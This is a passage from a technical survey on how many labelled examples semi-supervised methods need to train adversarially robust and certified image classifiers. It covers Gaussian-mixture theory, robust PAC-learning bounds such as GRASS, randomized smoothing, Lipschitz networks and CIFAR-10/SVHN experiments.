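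The number of labels must grow slightly for the error to keep falling at the best rate as unlabelled data accumulates. *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023) shows this for standard error. With m labels, the probability of confusing the two clouds is about e^(−ms²/2). Confusing them makes most predictions wrong, so this probability has to fall along with the rest of the error. That takes a number of labels proportional to log(u)/s², where u is the number of unlabelled inputs. At s = 1, keeping the probability below 1/u takes about 22 labels with 50,000 unlabelled inputs and 31 with 5 million. In the earlier two-classifier example, the same hundredfold increase in data raised the number of labels SSDRL required tenfold, from 5,000 to 50,000, although the proportion fell from 10% to 1%.

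### Irrelevant and shifted data

All of these results assume that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two clouds as the labelled ones, which is rarely true of data from the internet. Carmon and colleagues suppose instead that only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant and the rest is noise centred on the origin. Each irrelevant input adds noise to the average but no signal, so the signal shrinks from rμ to αrμ. The total number of unlabelled inputs required grows by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant ones by a factor of 1/α.

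If 10% of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the guarantee in the example needs 180 million of them, 18 million relevant, instead of 1.8 million, though ten labels are still enough. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, for some choices of μ, self-training fails when the total number of unlabelled inputs is below a constant times ε²σ²/α², so a better proof could not remove this growth. A developer who could filter out the irrelevant inputs first would avoid it. Unequal class sizes don't increase the amount of data needed, because the original guarantee holds for any proportions of the two classes.

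Data from a shifted distribution can be worse, because it may be misleading. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measure how far each class centre in the unlabelled data lies from the corresponding labelled centre, and divide by the distance between the two unlabelled centres. If the larger of the two ratios is below a constant of at most 1/4, then a fixed number of labels and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to ε²√d·log d give a robust error of at most 1% in high dimensions. If the larger ratio can be 1/2 or more, the worst-case robust error is at least 49%.

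These limits make sense geometrically. Suppose the labelled clouds are centred at μ and −μ, and the unlabelled ones at ν and −ν. A ratio below 1/4 means that ν is within 30 degrees of μ, so a classifier that learns ν still separates the labelled clouds. Ratios above 1/2 include the case where ν is at right angles to μ. The second average then converges on a direction that is useless for the real task, and more unlabelled data only makes the estimate of that direction more precise. The theorems leave open whether unlabelled data helps when the ratio is between 1/4 and 1/2.

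Deng and colleagues have a second result for domains that differ more but share the same informative coordinates. The developer can use unlabelled data to identify those coordinates, then train on them using only the labelled data. With k informative coordinates, the number of labels required is proportional to ε²√k·log d. If 10,000 coordinates out of a billion are informative, √k is 100, compared with about 31,600 for √d. This is a large saving, but the number of labels is no longer constant.

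Saberi and colleagues do not require the clouds to be well separated. Their method has a bound that depends on the number of labels m, the number of unlabelled inputs u, and the Wasserstein distance Δ between the two input distributions. Leaving out constants and the terms for the confidence level, the excess adversarial loss is at most of the order of

γ·√( (d/m)·( Δ(‖μ‖² + σ²) + √(d/(2u + m)) ) ) + √(1/m)

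More unlabelled data reduces only the √(d/(2u + m)) term. The shift Δ adds an error that unlabelled data can't remove, and the final √(1/m) term depends only on the number of labels. At 95% confidence, reducing that final term to 0.1 takes about 600 labels, ignoring the constant in front of it. This number doesn't depend on the dimension, but it is far larger than one or ten.

For standard error, Saberi and colleagues' bound improves on the usual one for labelled data alone when u is at least of the order of m²/d and Δ is at most of the order of d/m. With m = 4,000 labels and d = 3,072 coordinates, m²/d is about 5,200, a modest number of images. Making the required number of labels independent of the dimension takes much stricter conditions: about d³ unlabelled inputs, or 29 billion at the same image size, and a shift no larger than about 1/d. Saberi and colleagues have no matching lower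 bound, so the real requirements may be much milder.

In simulations on Gaussian clouds with 200 coordinates, ten labels gave a standard accuracy of 59%, and adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs raised it to 82%. Forty labels with the same unlabelled inputs also gave 82%, and 10,000 labels with no unlabelled inputs gave 83%. With ten labels, shifting the unlabelled data by half the length of μ lowered accuracy only to 81%.

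### Clouds that overlap, and data without clouds

The value of unlabelled inputs depends on how well separated the clouds are. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates the best possible standard accuracy with and without labels. When the clouds are well separated, labelled data adds almost nothing to what a learner can infer from the inputs alone.

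For overlapping clouds, Țifrea and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess standard error is proportional to

d/(s·m + s³·u)

as long as there is enough data for the error to be small. One unlabelled input is therefore worth s² labelled ones when s is below 1. At s = 0.1, it takes 100 unlabelled inputs to replace one label. They also show that no method has a better rate than the better of two simple options, which are to ignore the unlabelled data, or to find the clouds without labels and use the labels only to name them. Combining both kinds of data can still lower the error by a constant factor, and in their experiments it did.

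The number of labels needed for robustness also depends on the shape of the noise. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white image, and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more labels to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more labels for robustness than for standard accuracy, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. One label can be enough for both, in which case unlabelled data cannot reduce the number needed.

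The hardest case is when the inputs don't form clouds. In *Unlabeled Data Help*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) consider a developer who knows the general form of the relationship between inputs and labels, as in logistic regression, but nothing about how the inputs are distributed. They prove that the worst-case excess error then shrinks no faster than d/m, with or without an adversary. Plain unlabelled inputs can improve the constant but not the rate, so halving the excess error still takes about twice as many labels.

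They find an exception when the unlabelled inputs come with extra information, such as the rest of a photograph when the classifier sees only part of it. A model can learn to predict the extra information from the input without any labels. If the input and the extra information are independent given the label, the best rate improves to d/(m + u), so an unlabelled input counts as much as a labelled one. But the theorem assumes that the number of labelled examples is much larger than the cube of the dimension, so it doesn't show that a few labels are enough.

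Sometimes even unlimited unlabelled data doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Țifrea and colleagues cite an earlier result for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the label depends on whether the input is above an unknown threshold. The distribution of inputs is the same wherever the threshold is, so in the worst case a semi-supervised learner needs as many labels as a supervised one.

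## How many labels are needed whatever the data distribution

The counts for Gaussian clouds hold only if the data form such clouds. Another branch of theory assumes nothing about the shape of the data and restricts the family of classifiers instead. The number of labels it requires depends on how freely classifiers in the family can label whole perturbation sets.

### Learning for every distribution

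The standard framework for such results is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner PAC-learns a family of classifiers if, for every data distribution, its error is within ε of the lowest error in the family with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples may depend on ε, δ and the family, but not on the distribution. The realisable case assumes that some classifier in the family has zero error, while the agnostic case does not.

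The VC dimension largely determines how many examples this takes. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a classifier that answers "positive" above some threshold on a line can give one point either label. It cannot label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative, so the VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers of inputs with d coordinates have a VC dimension of d + 1. Apart from constant factors, ordinary learning takes

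(VC + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realisable case, and (VC + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

In ordinary PAC learning, unlabelled data generally cannot reduce these numbers by much in the worst case. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proves that it can in robust learning. Robust PAC learning replaces the error with the robust error, and two quantities that Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019 then matter alongside the VC dimension.

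### Labelling whole perturbation sets

The first quantity, VC_U, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way while giving all points in each input's perturbation set B(x) the same label as the input. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, VC_U is at most 1 even for the family of all possible classifiers. Only the two constant classifiers are then stable, and one label is enough to choose between them.

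The second quantity is the robust shattering dimension, RS_U. It counts points x₁, x₂, … that an adversary can reach from two different starting inputs, zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻. For every pattern of signs, some classifier must label the whole perturbation set of zᵢ⁺ positive wherever the sign is positive, and the whole perturbation set of zᵢ⁻ negative wherever it is negative. The two starting inputs may coincide, which gives VC_U as a special case, so

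VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ VC.

Montasser and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which the first two quantities are as far apart as possible. The construction uses a long row of pairs of balls, where the two balls in each pair touch at exactly one point and different pairs are well separated. Every classifier labels the left ball of each pair positive and the right ball negative, except at the touching point, which it may label either way, independently for each pair. It labels the rest of the space positive.

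No ball can receive both labels, because every ball contains points whose label never changes, so VC_U is 0. But the touching points belong to both balls, and for each pair, one classifier labels the whole left ball positive and another labels the whole right ball negative. The family contains a classifier for every combination of these choices, so RS_U equals the number of pairs, which can be infinite.

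Now suppose there are 1,000 equally common pairs and only one centre from each pair ever occurs as an input. A robust classifier must label the touching point positive if that centre is the left one and negative if it is the right one. A learner that has seen no input from a pair can only guess the touching point's label. After 100 examples, it has seen nothing from about 90% of the pairs, so its expected robust error is about 45%. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 2,300 examples, but none of them needs a label, because left centres are always positive and right centres always negative, so the learner only has to see which centres occur.

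The gap also appears for linear classifiers, which are used in practice. Attias and colleagues consider inputs within distance 1 of the origin and Euclidean perturbations of up to r. VC_U is then about 1/r², while the VC dimension is d + 1, where d is the number of input coordinates. For r = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, VC_U is about 100 and the VC dimension is 3,073.

They don't calculate RS_U for this family, but it is at least d − 1. Suppose d − 1 points lie at distance 0.5 from the origin along different axes, and the two starting inputs for each point lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below it along the remaining axis. A horizontal boundary tilted very slightly towards or away from each point can keep every chosen ball on the correct side. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a robust error of 10% therefore takes about 31,000 labels without unlabelled data and about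 1,000 with enough of it.

### The algorithm

The algorithm that achieves this saving resembles the self-training that Carmon and colleagues analysed for Gaussian clouds. Attias and colleagues call it GRASS, for "generic adversarially-robust semi-supervised" learner. In the realisable case it works as follows:

1. Go through every classifier in the family and mark its prediction at x as undefined if any allowed perturbation of x would change that prediction. An undefined prediction counts as an error whatever the true label is.
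2. Learn this modified family from the labelled examples, aiming for a standard error of at most ε/3. Call the result h₁.
3. Use h₁ to label the unlabelled pool.
4. Run a robust supervised learner on the pool, using the original family and the labels from h₁. Call the result h₂, and output it.

The first step reduces the number of labels needed. A modified classifier gives x a definite label only if the original gives that label to all of B(x), so the VC dimension of the modified family is exactly VC_U. The best classifier loses no accuracy when modified, because it already gives a single label to all of B(x) for practically every input x that occurs.

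Picking any classifier that fits the labelled data can fail for families with undefined predictions. Step 2 therefore needs a different learner, which labels each new input by comparing all the labellings of the training set that the family allows.

h₁ may have no robustness at all, since step 2 controls only its standard error. The robustness comes from step 4, and the proof bounds the final error by adding up three terms of ε/3:

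- Some classifier in the family has zero robust error under the true labels. Under the labels from h₁, it is wrong only where h₁ is wrong, which is at most ε/3 of the time.
- The robust learner comes within ε/3 of the best classifier on the data it receives, so h₂ has a robust error of at most 2ε/3 under the labels from h₁.
- Switching back to the true labels changes the outcome only where h₁ is wrong, which adds at most another ε/3.

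With ε = 3%, h₁'s mistakes affect at most 1% of inputs, but the proof counts them twice. Each of the two learning steps fails with probability at most δ/2, so the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### How much data each step takes

Up to constants, step 2 requires

(VC_U/ε)·log²(VC_U/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

labelled examples. No method can use fewer than the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε in the worst case, however much unlabelled data it has, so the count is optimal apart from the logarithms. If the learner knows which inputs can occur, even the logarithms disappear. It can discard every classifier that is unstable on any of those inputs and run an ordinary learner on the rest.

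When a perfectly robust classifier exists, the same number of labels is needed even if the only goal is low standard error. Achieving robustness as well in this setting therefore takes unlabelled data but no extra labels.

The pool of labelled and unlabelled examples has to be larger, at least on the order of RS_U/ε. With the best robust learner known in 2022, the upper bound for the pool was about VC·VC*/ε, where VC* is the dual VC dimension. This dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers and can be as large as 2^(VC+1) − 1. A family with a VC dimension of 10 could therefore need a pool about 2,000 times as large as for ordinary learning.

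Two results from 2026 remove this factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that robust supervised learning takes only the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realisable case. That is the same as ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover data on which the best classifier has a small robust error R, with a bound on the excess error proportional to

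√( R·(VC + log(1/δ))/m ) + (VC + log(1/δ))/m

for m examples. In step 4 of GRASS, R is at most ε/3, so a pool of the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε is enough.

These results also make unlabelled data look less valuable than it did in 2022. Attias and colleagues pointed out that even an ordinary learner in step 2, using about VC/ε labels, would need exponentially fewer labels than the supervised methods of the time. Supervised methods now need no more than about VC/ε labels too. In the worst case, unlabelled data therefore saves many labels only when VC_U is far below the VC dimension, as it is for the linear classifiers above.

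Robust and ordinary learners need the same number of examples in the worst case over all distributions. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness requires more data for Gaussian clouds, because their proof concerns one kind of distribution. When the clouds are well separated, an ordinary learner needs far fewer examples than in its worst case, but the number a robust learner needs does not fall as much.

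### Why the answer may lie outside the family

The robust learner in step 4 sometimes has to output a classifier that isn't in the family. In the earlier example from Montasser and colleagues, each classifier is wrong only at its own isolated points near some of the images, and a learner that has seen too few images cannot tell whether those errors matter. No two classifiers are wrong at the same point, so if any three of them vote, at most one is wrong at any point. Their majority vote is therefore right everywhere, which makes it perfectly robust, but it is not in the family.

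Attias and colleagues show that every semi-supervised learner that must choose from the family also fails on the same construction, unless it knows the input distribution completely.

Both 2026 methods rely on voting. Montasser draws random samples from the training data, trains a robust classifier on each and takes the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri do much the same with random subsets that include each example with probability 1/2. A single classifier fails if it misclassifies any point in the perturbation set, but the vote fails only if at least half of the classifiers misclassify the same point.

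The number of classifiers can be a problem, because Montasser's method needs about VC* of them. Montasser proves that this is unavoidable for some families. For these families, any learner that makes fewer than VC* calls to a robust training routine has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20% on some distribution, however many examples it has.

### When no classifier is perfectly robust

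In practice, a family of classifiers rarely contains one with zero robust error. Let η* (unrelated to the supervision ratio η) be the lowest robust error in the family. GRASS still works in this agnostic case, but η* appears three times in the sum. The last column of the table uses η* = 10% and ε = 3%.

| Quantity | Realisable case | Agnostic case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of h₁ | ε/3 | η* + ε/3 | 11% |
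| Best robust error in the family, using labels from h₁ | ε/3 | 2η* + ε/3 | 21% |
| Robust error of h₂, using labels from h₁ | 2ε/3 | 2η* + 2ε/3 | 22% |
| Robust error of h₂, using true labels | ε | 3η* + ε | 33% |

The learner now needs about VC_U/ε² labelled examples, again ignoring logarithms and the term for δ. A supervised learner with about VC/ε² labels would achieve an error of η* + ε, or 13% in the example. A developer who uses fewer labels may end up with two and a half times that error.

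For two classes, the guarantee is useful only if η* is below about 17%. A classifier that gives every input the more common label never changes its output under attack and is wrong at most half the time, so a bound of 3η* is useless if it exceeds 50%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison fails on about 25% of images under attack, although CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

The proof itself suggests a less pessimistic bound. If h₁ has a standard error of e, the same steps give

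robust error of h₂ ≤ η* + 2e + ε/3.

The factor of 3 arises because, with only VC_U/ε² labels, the theory guarantees only that e is at most η* + ε/3. On easier data, a few labels may produce much better pseudo-labels. If e were 2% in the example, the bound would be 15% instead of 33%. A developer could estimate e from some held-out labels, without attacking the model.

### How many labels the best error takes

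Attias and colleagues state that reaching η* + ε takes at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. They only sketch the proof, and the hard distributions in it differ in how often each input occurs, so a learner who knew the input distribution could tell them apart.

A variation on the touching balls shows that the number of labels needed can still be proportional to RS_U. Both centres of each pair occur, the left one twice as often as the right. The right centre is always negative, while the left is positive in a random three-quarters of the pairs and negative in the rest. The learner knows all this except which pairs have a positive left centre.

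In a pair with a positive left centre, the best classifier in the family is robustly correct on the left centre, which makes up two-thirds of that pair's inputs. In a pair where both centres are negative, it can be correct only on the right one, because every classifier in the family labels most of the left ball positive. Averaging over the pairs gives an η* of about 41.7%.

A learner without a label for a left centre must choose a label for the touching point. If it chooses positive, it is correct on the left centre with probability 3/4, for an average accuracy of 3/4 × 2/3 = 50%. If it chooses negative, it is correct on the right centre, and on the left centre with probability 1/4, for an average accuracy of 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 50%. Its error is 50% either way. With the left centre's label, it can reduce the average error to 25%, which is lower than the family's error because the learner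 can also label a whole left ball negative.

To get within one percentage point of η*, the learner needs labels for the left centres of at least 29% of the pairs, however much unlabelled data it has. That is 2,900 labels for 10,000 pairs and 290,000 for a million, although VC_U is 0 in both cases.

The lowest error that can be guaranteed with only about VC_U/ε² labels is still unknown. Leaving out ε, GRASS guarantees an error of at most 3η*, and Attias and colleagues state that no method can guarantee less than 1.5η*. If η* is 10%, the best possible guarantee would then lie between 15% and 30%.

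The argument for 3/2 is also incomplete. It uses pairs of touching balls on which the best classifier has an error of 50%, and it puts the error of a learner without labels at 75%. But such a learner could toss a coin for each pair and give both balls the same label, which would reduce its error to 50%. The variation above, where the two errors are 50% and 41.7%, supports a factor of 1.2, which would put the lower end at 12%. No later work seems to have narrowed the gap from either side.

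### Comparing with a slightly stronger adversary

Relaxing the comparison also makes the problem easier. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) lets the adversary move inputs by up to r but compares the learner with the classifier that does best against a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. A developer who picked r = 8/255 by convention would probably not object to a comparison at 8.8/255, where γ = 0.1.

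The same researchers used this idea to replace the complicated parts of GRASS in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025). In the realisable case, their learner goes through every possible labelling of the unlabelled pool. For each labelling that some classifier in the family fits robustly at the larger radius, it keeps one such classifier as a candidate. It then uses the labelled examples to choose among the candidates. The final predictor gives each input the label that the chosen candidate gives to the nearest point of a fine grid.

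Moving each input to the nearest grid point removes isolated flaws that lie between grid points. This move shifts the input by at most γr, so even after an adversary limited to r has perturbed it, the result is within (1 + γ)r of the original input. The candidate was trained to be stable within that distance.

Few labels suffice because there are few candidates to choose from. A pool of u images produces at most about u^VC_V candidates, where VC_V is VC_U calculated at the larger radius and is never greater than VC_U. The number of labels needed to choose among N candidates is proportional to log N, which here is at most about VC_V·log u. For 50,000 images, log u is about 11.

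In the 2025 bounds, tolerance also reduced the amount of unlabelled data needed, from about VC·VC*/ε to the order of VC·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The tolerant bound does not depend on the dual dimension VC*, but its factor d·log(1 + 1/γ) is over 7,000 for CIFAR-10 images with γ = 0.1. The 2026 bounds contain neither VC* nor this factor and do not require tolerance, so tolerance no longer saves data.

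The remaining advantage is a simpler output. It is a slightly rounded version of a single classifier from the family, which Ashtiani and colleagues call "almost proper", instead of a vote among many. They show that the rounding is necessary by constructing a family in which each classifier has flaws arbitrarily close to the images, so shrinking the adversary's radius doesn't help a learner that must choose from the family.

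The method is hard to run because a pool of 50,000 images has 2^50,000 possible labellings. In the agnostic case, it has the same factor of 3 as GRASS.

### A count that nobody can evaluate for a deep network

As with the Gaussian results, adding unlabelled inputs never breaks these guarantees, because the labelled examples alone determine h₁. In the linear example, 1,000 labels and 31,000 unlabelled inputs give a supervision ratio of about 3%. With ten million unlabelled inputs, the ratio would fall to 0.01% and the guarantee would still hold. Unlike the minimum supervision ratio, the number of labels needed does not depend on the data distribution.

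These theorems describe how the requirement grows, but most of them leave the constants unspecified. Hanneke and Shaeiri give one in part of their proof, where they show that, in the realisable case, the expected robust error of their basic method is at most about 60·VC/m after training on m examples. For linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, getting this bound below 10% requires 1.8 million examples. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound is below 100% only if the VC dimension is at most 833. The VC dimension of a deep network is typically at least of the order of its number of weights, which is often in the millions.

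VC_U could be much smaller, but nobody seems to have calculated it for a deep network on real images. It may still be too large for the formula VC_U/ε to give a practical number of labels. If a network can robustly fit every possible labelling of 10,000 images, VC_U is at least 10,000. The formula then gives at least 100,000 labels for a robust error of 10%, twice as many as CIFAR-10 has for training.

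The learners in these theorems also differ from the methods people use to train networks. Step 4 of GRASS needs a routine that finds the classifier with the lowest robust error on its training data. As with SSDRL, gradient descent on a deep network may not find it. A developer who trained a network on pseudo-labels would follow the algorithm's outline, but the algorithm's guarantee would not apply to that network.

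## How many labels models with per-input certificates have needed

Nobody can yet evaluate those label counts for a deep network, but researchers can measure the certified accuracy of any network, however few labels it was trained with. They can hide some of a dataset's labels, train on what remains and measure how much certified accuracy falls. Carmon and colleagues did this in 2019 with five numbers of labels, and no later study seems to have repeated the experiment for certified accuracy. Newer models certify far more images, but they use every label in the dataset and often benefit from extra labels used to build a pre-trained model or an image filter.

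### How a prediction gets its certificate

Randomized smoothing can certify the predictions of any classifier. It makes thousands of copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the original image with an ℓ2 norm below

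R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(84%) is about 1.

The formula works because moving the image moves all its noisy copies with it. With two classes, the worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. If 84% of the copies are on the winning side, the boundary is one standard deviation of the noise from the image, and the image has to move that far before the vote is tied.

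For a neural network, the procedure has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies, so it uses a lower confidence bound in its place. It usually replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The simpler formula certifies nothing when p_A is 50% or less. The original formula can still give a positive radius in that case, and Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) developed tighter confidence intervals for it in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*.

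Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,700 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 96.4%, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.80 = 0.45. On CIFAR-10, this radius also covers changes of up to 2/255 to each of an image's 3,072 numbers, because the ℓ2 norm of such a change is at most 2√3072/255, or 0.435. Covering the more common limit of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, but at this noise level even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.80.

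The other main approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change. A network is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d moves the output scores by at most K·d. If the top score leads the next by M, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

M / (√2 · K)

The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers often build networks from orthogonal layers, which preserve distances and keep K at 1. Such a network certifies a radius of 36/255 (0.141), the usual benchmark for this approach, whenever the top score leads the next by at least 0.2. The certificate takes one pass through the network instead of thousands and cannot fail because of sampling error, but these networks are harder to train to high accuracy.

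### Robust self-training

Robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' version of pseudo-labelling for neural networks, trains its two networks differently. The first is an ordinary classifier, which gives each unlabelled image a hard pseudo-label ŷ. The second learns from all the images to be both accurate and stable, with a weight of w on the unlabelled ones. For this second network, Carmon and colleagues minimise

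Σ_labelled L(x, y) + w · Σ_unlabelled L(x, ŷ)

For models that they certify by smoothing, the loss is

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) + β · E[ KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + noise) ) ]

The first part of L rewards accuracy. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that doesn't use the label and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities when noise is added. Carmon and colleagues set β to 6. Unlike in SSDRL, a developer can lower w to stop a large pool of unlabelled images from outweighing the labelled ones.

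Trained with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the first network classifies about 96% of unaltered test images correctly. The final smoothed network classifies 80.7% correctly, so its labels would have been much less accurate.

Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones raised the method's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. This was a strong result in 2019, when the best single model that Carmon and colleagues compared against had 53.9%. About 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the gain.

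The training objective mattered more than the extra images. Carmon and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 13 points, without any unlabelled data, by replacing ordinary training on noisy images with the stability loss. The pseudo-labels also helped, since applying only the stability penalty to the unlabelled images, which requires no pseudo-labels, produced a much smaller gain than full self-training.

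The experiment on SVHN, the house-number dataset, measured how much errors in the pseudo-labels reduced performance. SVHN has about 73,000 standard training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues replaced the extra images' labels with pseudo-labels and compared the result with training on the true labels.

| ℓ2 radius | 73,000 labels only | With 531,000 pseudo-labels | With 531,000 true labels |
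|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.22 | 80.2% | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| 0.435 | 65.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| 0.555 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |

Using over half a million true labels instead of pseudo-labels added at most 0.4 points. But the first network was trained on 73,000 labels and mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images. The result shows that true labels add little once pseudo-labels are nearly perfect, but it doesn't show how many labels are needed to make pseudo-labels that accurate.

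### Training with 2,000 to 32,000 labels

Carmon and colleagues addressed that question in a further experiment on CIFAR-10. They kept the labels of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 randomly chosen training images and moved the rest of the 50,000 into the unlabelled pool. The supervision ratio ranged from 0.36% to 5.8%, but the total stayed at 550,000 images, so only the quality of the pseudo-labels changed.

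With 8,000 labels, a ratio of 1.5%, the certified model did about as well as the one trained on all 50,000 labels without unlabelled images. The paper's main text states that 8,000 labels are enough to exceed that baseline, but the appendix calls the two "comparable". The paper shows the certified results for the five label counts only as curves, without numerical values, so the more cautious wording seems safer.

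The baseline's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.435 was 58.6%. If the 8,000-label model matched it, then removing 42,000 labels lowered certified accuracy by about 5 points from the 63.8% reached with all the labels plus the unlabelled images. Without unlabelled images, the drop would probably have been much larger. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 50,000 images to 8,000, which is 2.6 halvings, would lower it by about 13 points. That measurement comes from a survey of Lipschitz networks, so the comparison with smoothing is rough.

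Carmon and colleagues regard their results as a crude lower bound on what is possible with few labels. They trained their first network only on the labelled images, using ordinary supervised learning. Standard semi-supervised methods would have produced better pseudo-labels from the same 2,000 or 4,000 labels, without any change to the second stage.

### The labels behind the unlabelled images

The 8,000-label result also depended on labels that the experiment did not count. The 500,000 unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through search engines, and most images in it show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a million random images from the collection to train a filter that recognised the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They then took the 50,000 images for each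 of the ten classes about which the filter was most confident.

The first network in the 8,000-label experiment had an unusually easy task because its unlabelled images were balanced across the classes and a classifier trained on all the labels had picked out the clearest-looking examples. A developer with only 8,000 labels would have had to train that classifier on those.

Carmon and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that a slightly worse filter would have made little difference. They base this on a separate experiment that mixed the selected images with random ones. Certified accuracy was close to its best when about 80% of the pool was relevant, and still improved noticeably at 50%. At 20% or below, adding the unlabelled images lowered accuracy. But that experiment used a smaller network and used all 50,000 labels to produce pseudo-labels. Poor pseudo-labels and irrelevant images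 may do more damage together than either alone, and nobody seems to have tested the combination under certification.

Removing labels from a benchmark gives a cleaner pool of unlabelled data than a developer would find on the internet. The 42,000 CIFAR-10 images whose labels were hidden still reflect human judgement, because people had already checked that each showed one of the ten classes. SVHN's extra images do too, since they all show house numbers.

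### Better training with the same labels

Later work in 2019 improved the training but kept the full set of labels. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained the base network to resist attacks on the smoothed classifier. The attacks are used only in training, and the certificates still come from the noisy vote. The researchers then tried adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, or pretraining the network on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training images.

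| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 labels only | With unlabelled images | With ImageNet pre-training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

At small radii, half a million unlabelled images helped about as much as ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled ones, and combining the two added almost nothing. Neither helped much beyond a radius of 1. The best model reached 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, more than four points above Carmon and colleagues' result. It probably used one of the two sources of extra data, since interpolating between the results of models trained on CIFAR-10 labels alone gives only about 62%.

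Lipschitz networks showed the opposite pattern. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) trained one on CIFAR-10 with and without the same 500,000 images. The extra images raised certified accuracy from 36.3% to 42.4% at a radius of 108/255, but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.9% at 36/255. They also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.1% to 71.9%.

Poor pseudo-labels may explain the loss. Xu and colleagues' first network had the same constrained design as their second, and networks of that design classify only about 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Carmon and colleagues' ordinary network, trained on the same 50,000 labels, reached about 96%. Xu and colleagues therefore probably got far worse pseudo-labels from the same number of labels.

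Their own theory suggests that this matters. For two classes, and under assumptions about how the data cluster, they bound the second network's error by

4/(c − 1) × (error of the first network) + (2c + 2)/(c − 1) × μ

μ is the share of images too close to the other class to be separated from it, and c is at most 1 divided by the first network's highest per-class error rate. They assume c is greater than 3 and conclude the second network will usually be more accurate than the first. But 4/(c − 1) is below 1 only if c is greater than 5, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the first network mislabels less than a fifth of each class. A network with 77% accuracy on balanced classes cannot meet that condition.

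On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the unlabelled data did not help much. Xu and colleagues blame the first network, which was less than 50% accurate with 500 labels per class. Another possible cause is the choice of unlabelled images. They describe using Carmon and colleagues' pool, which the filter had selected for CIFAR-10's ten classes. If they used the same pool for CIFAR-100, most of it was irrelevant, because CIFAR-100 has different classes.

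### Generated images

Since 2023, researchers have mostly replaced collected images with generated ones. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) added up to ten million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each pass through the data, 30% of the images were real and 70% were generated.

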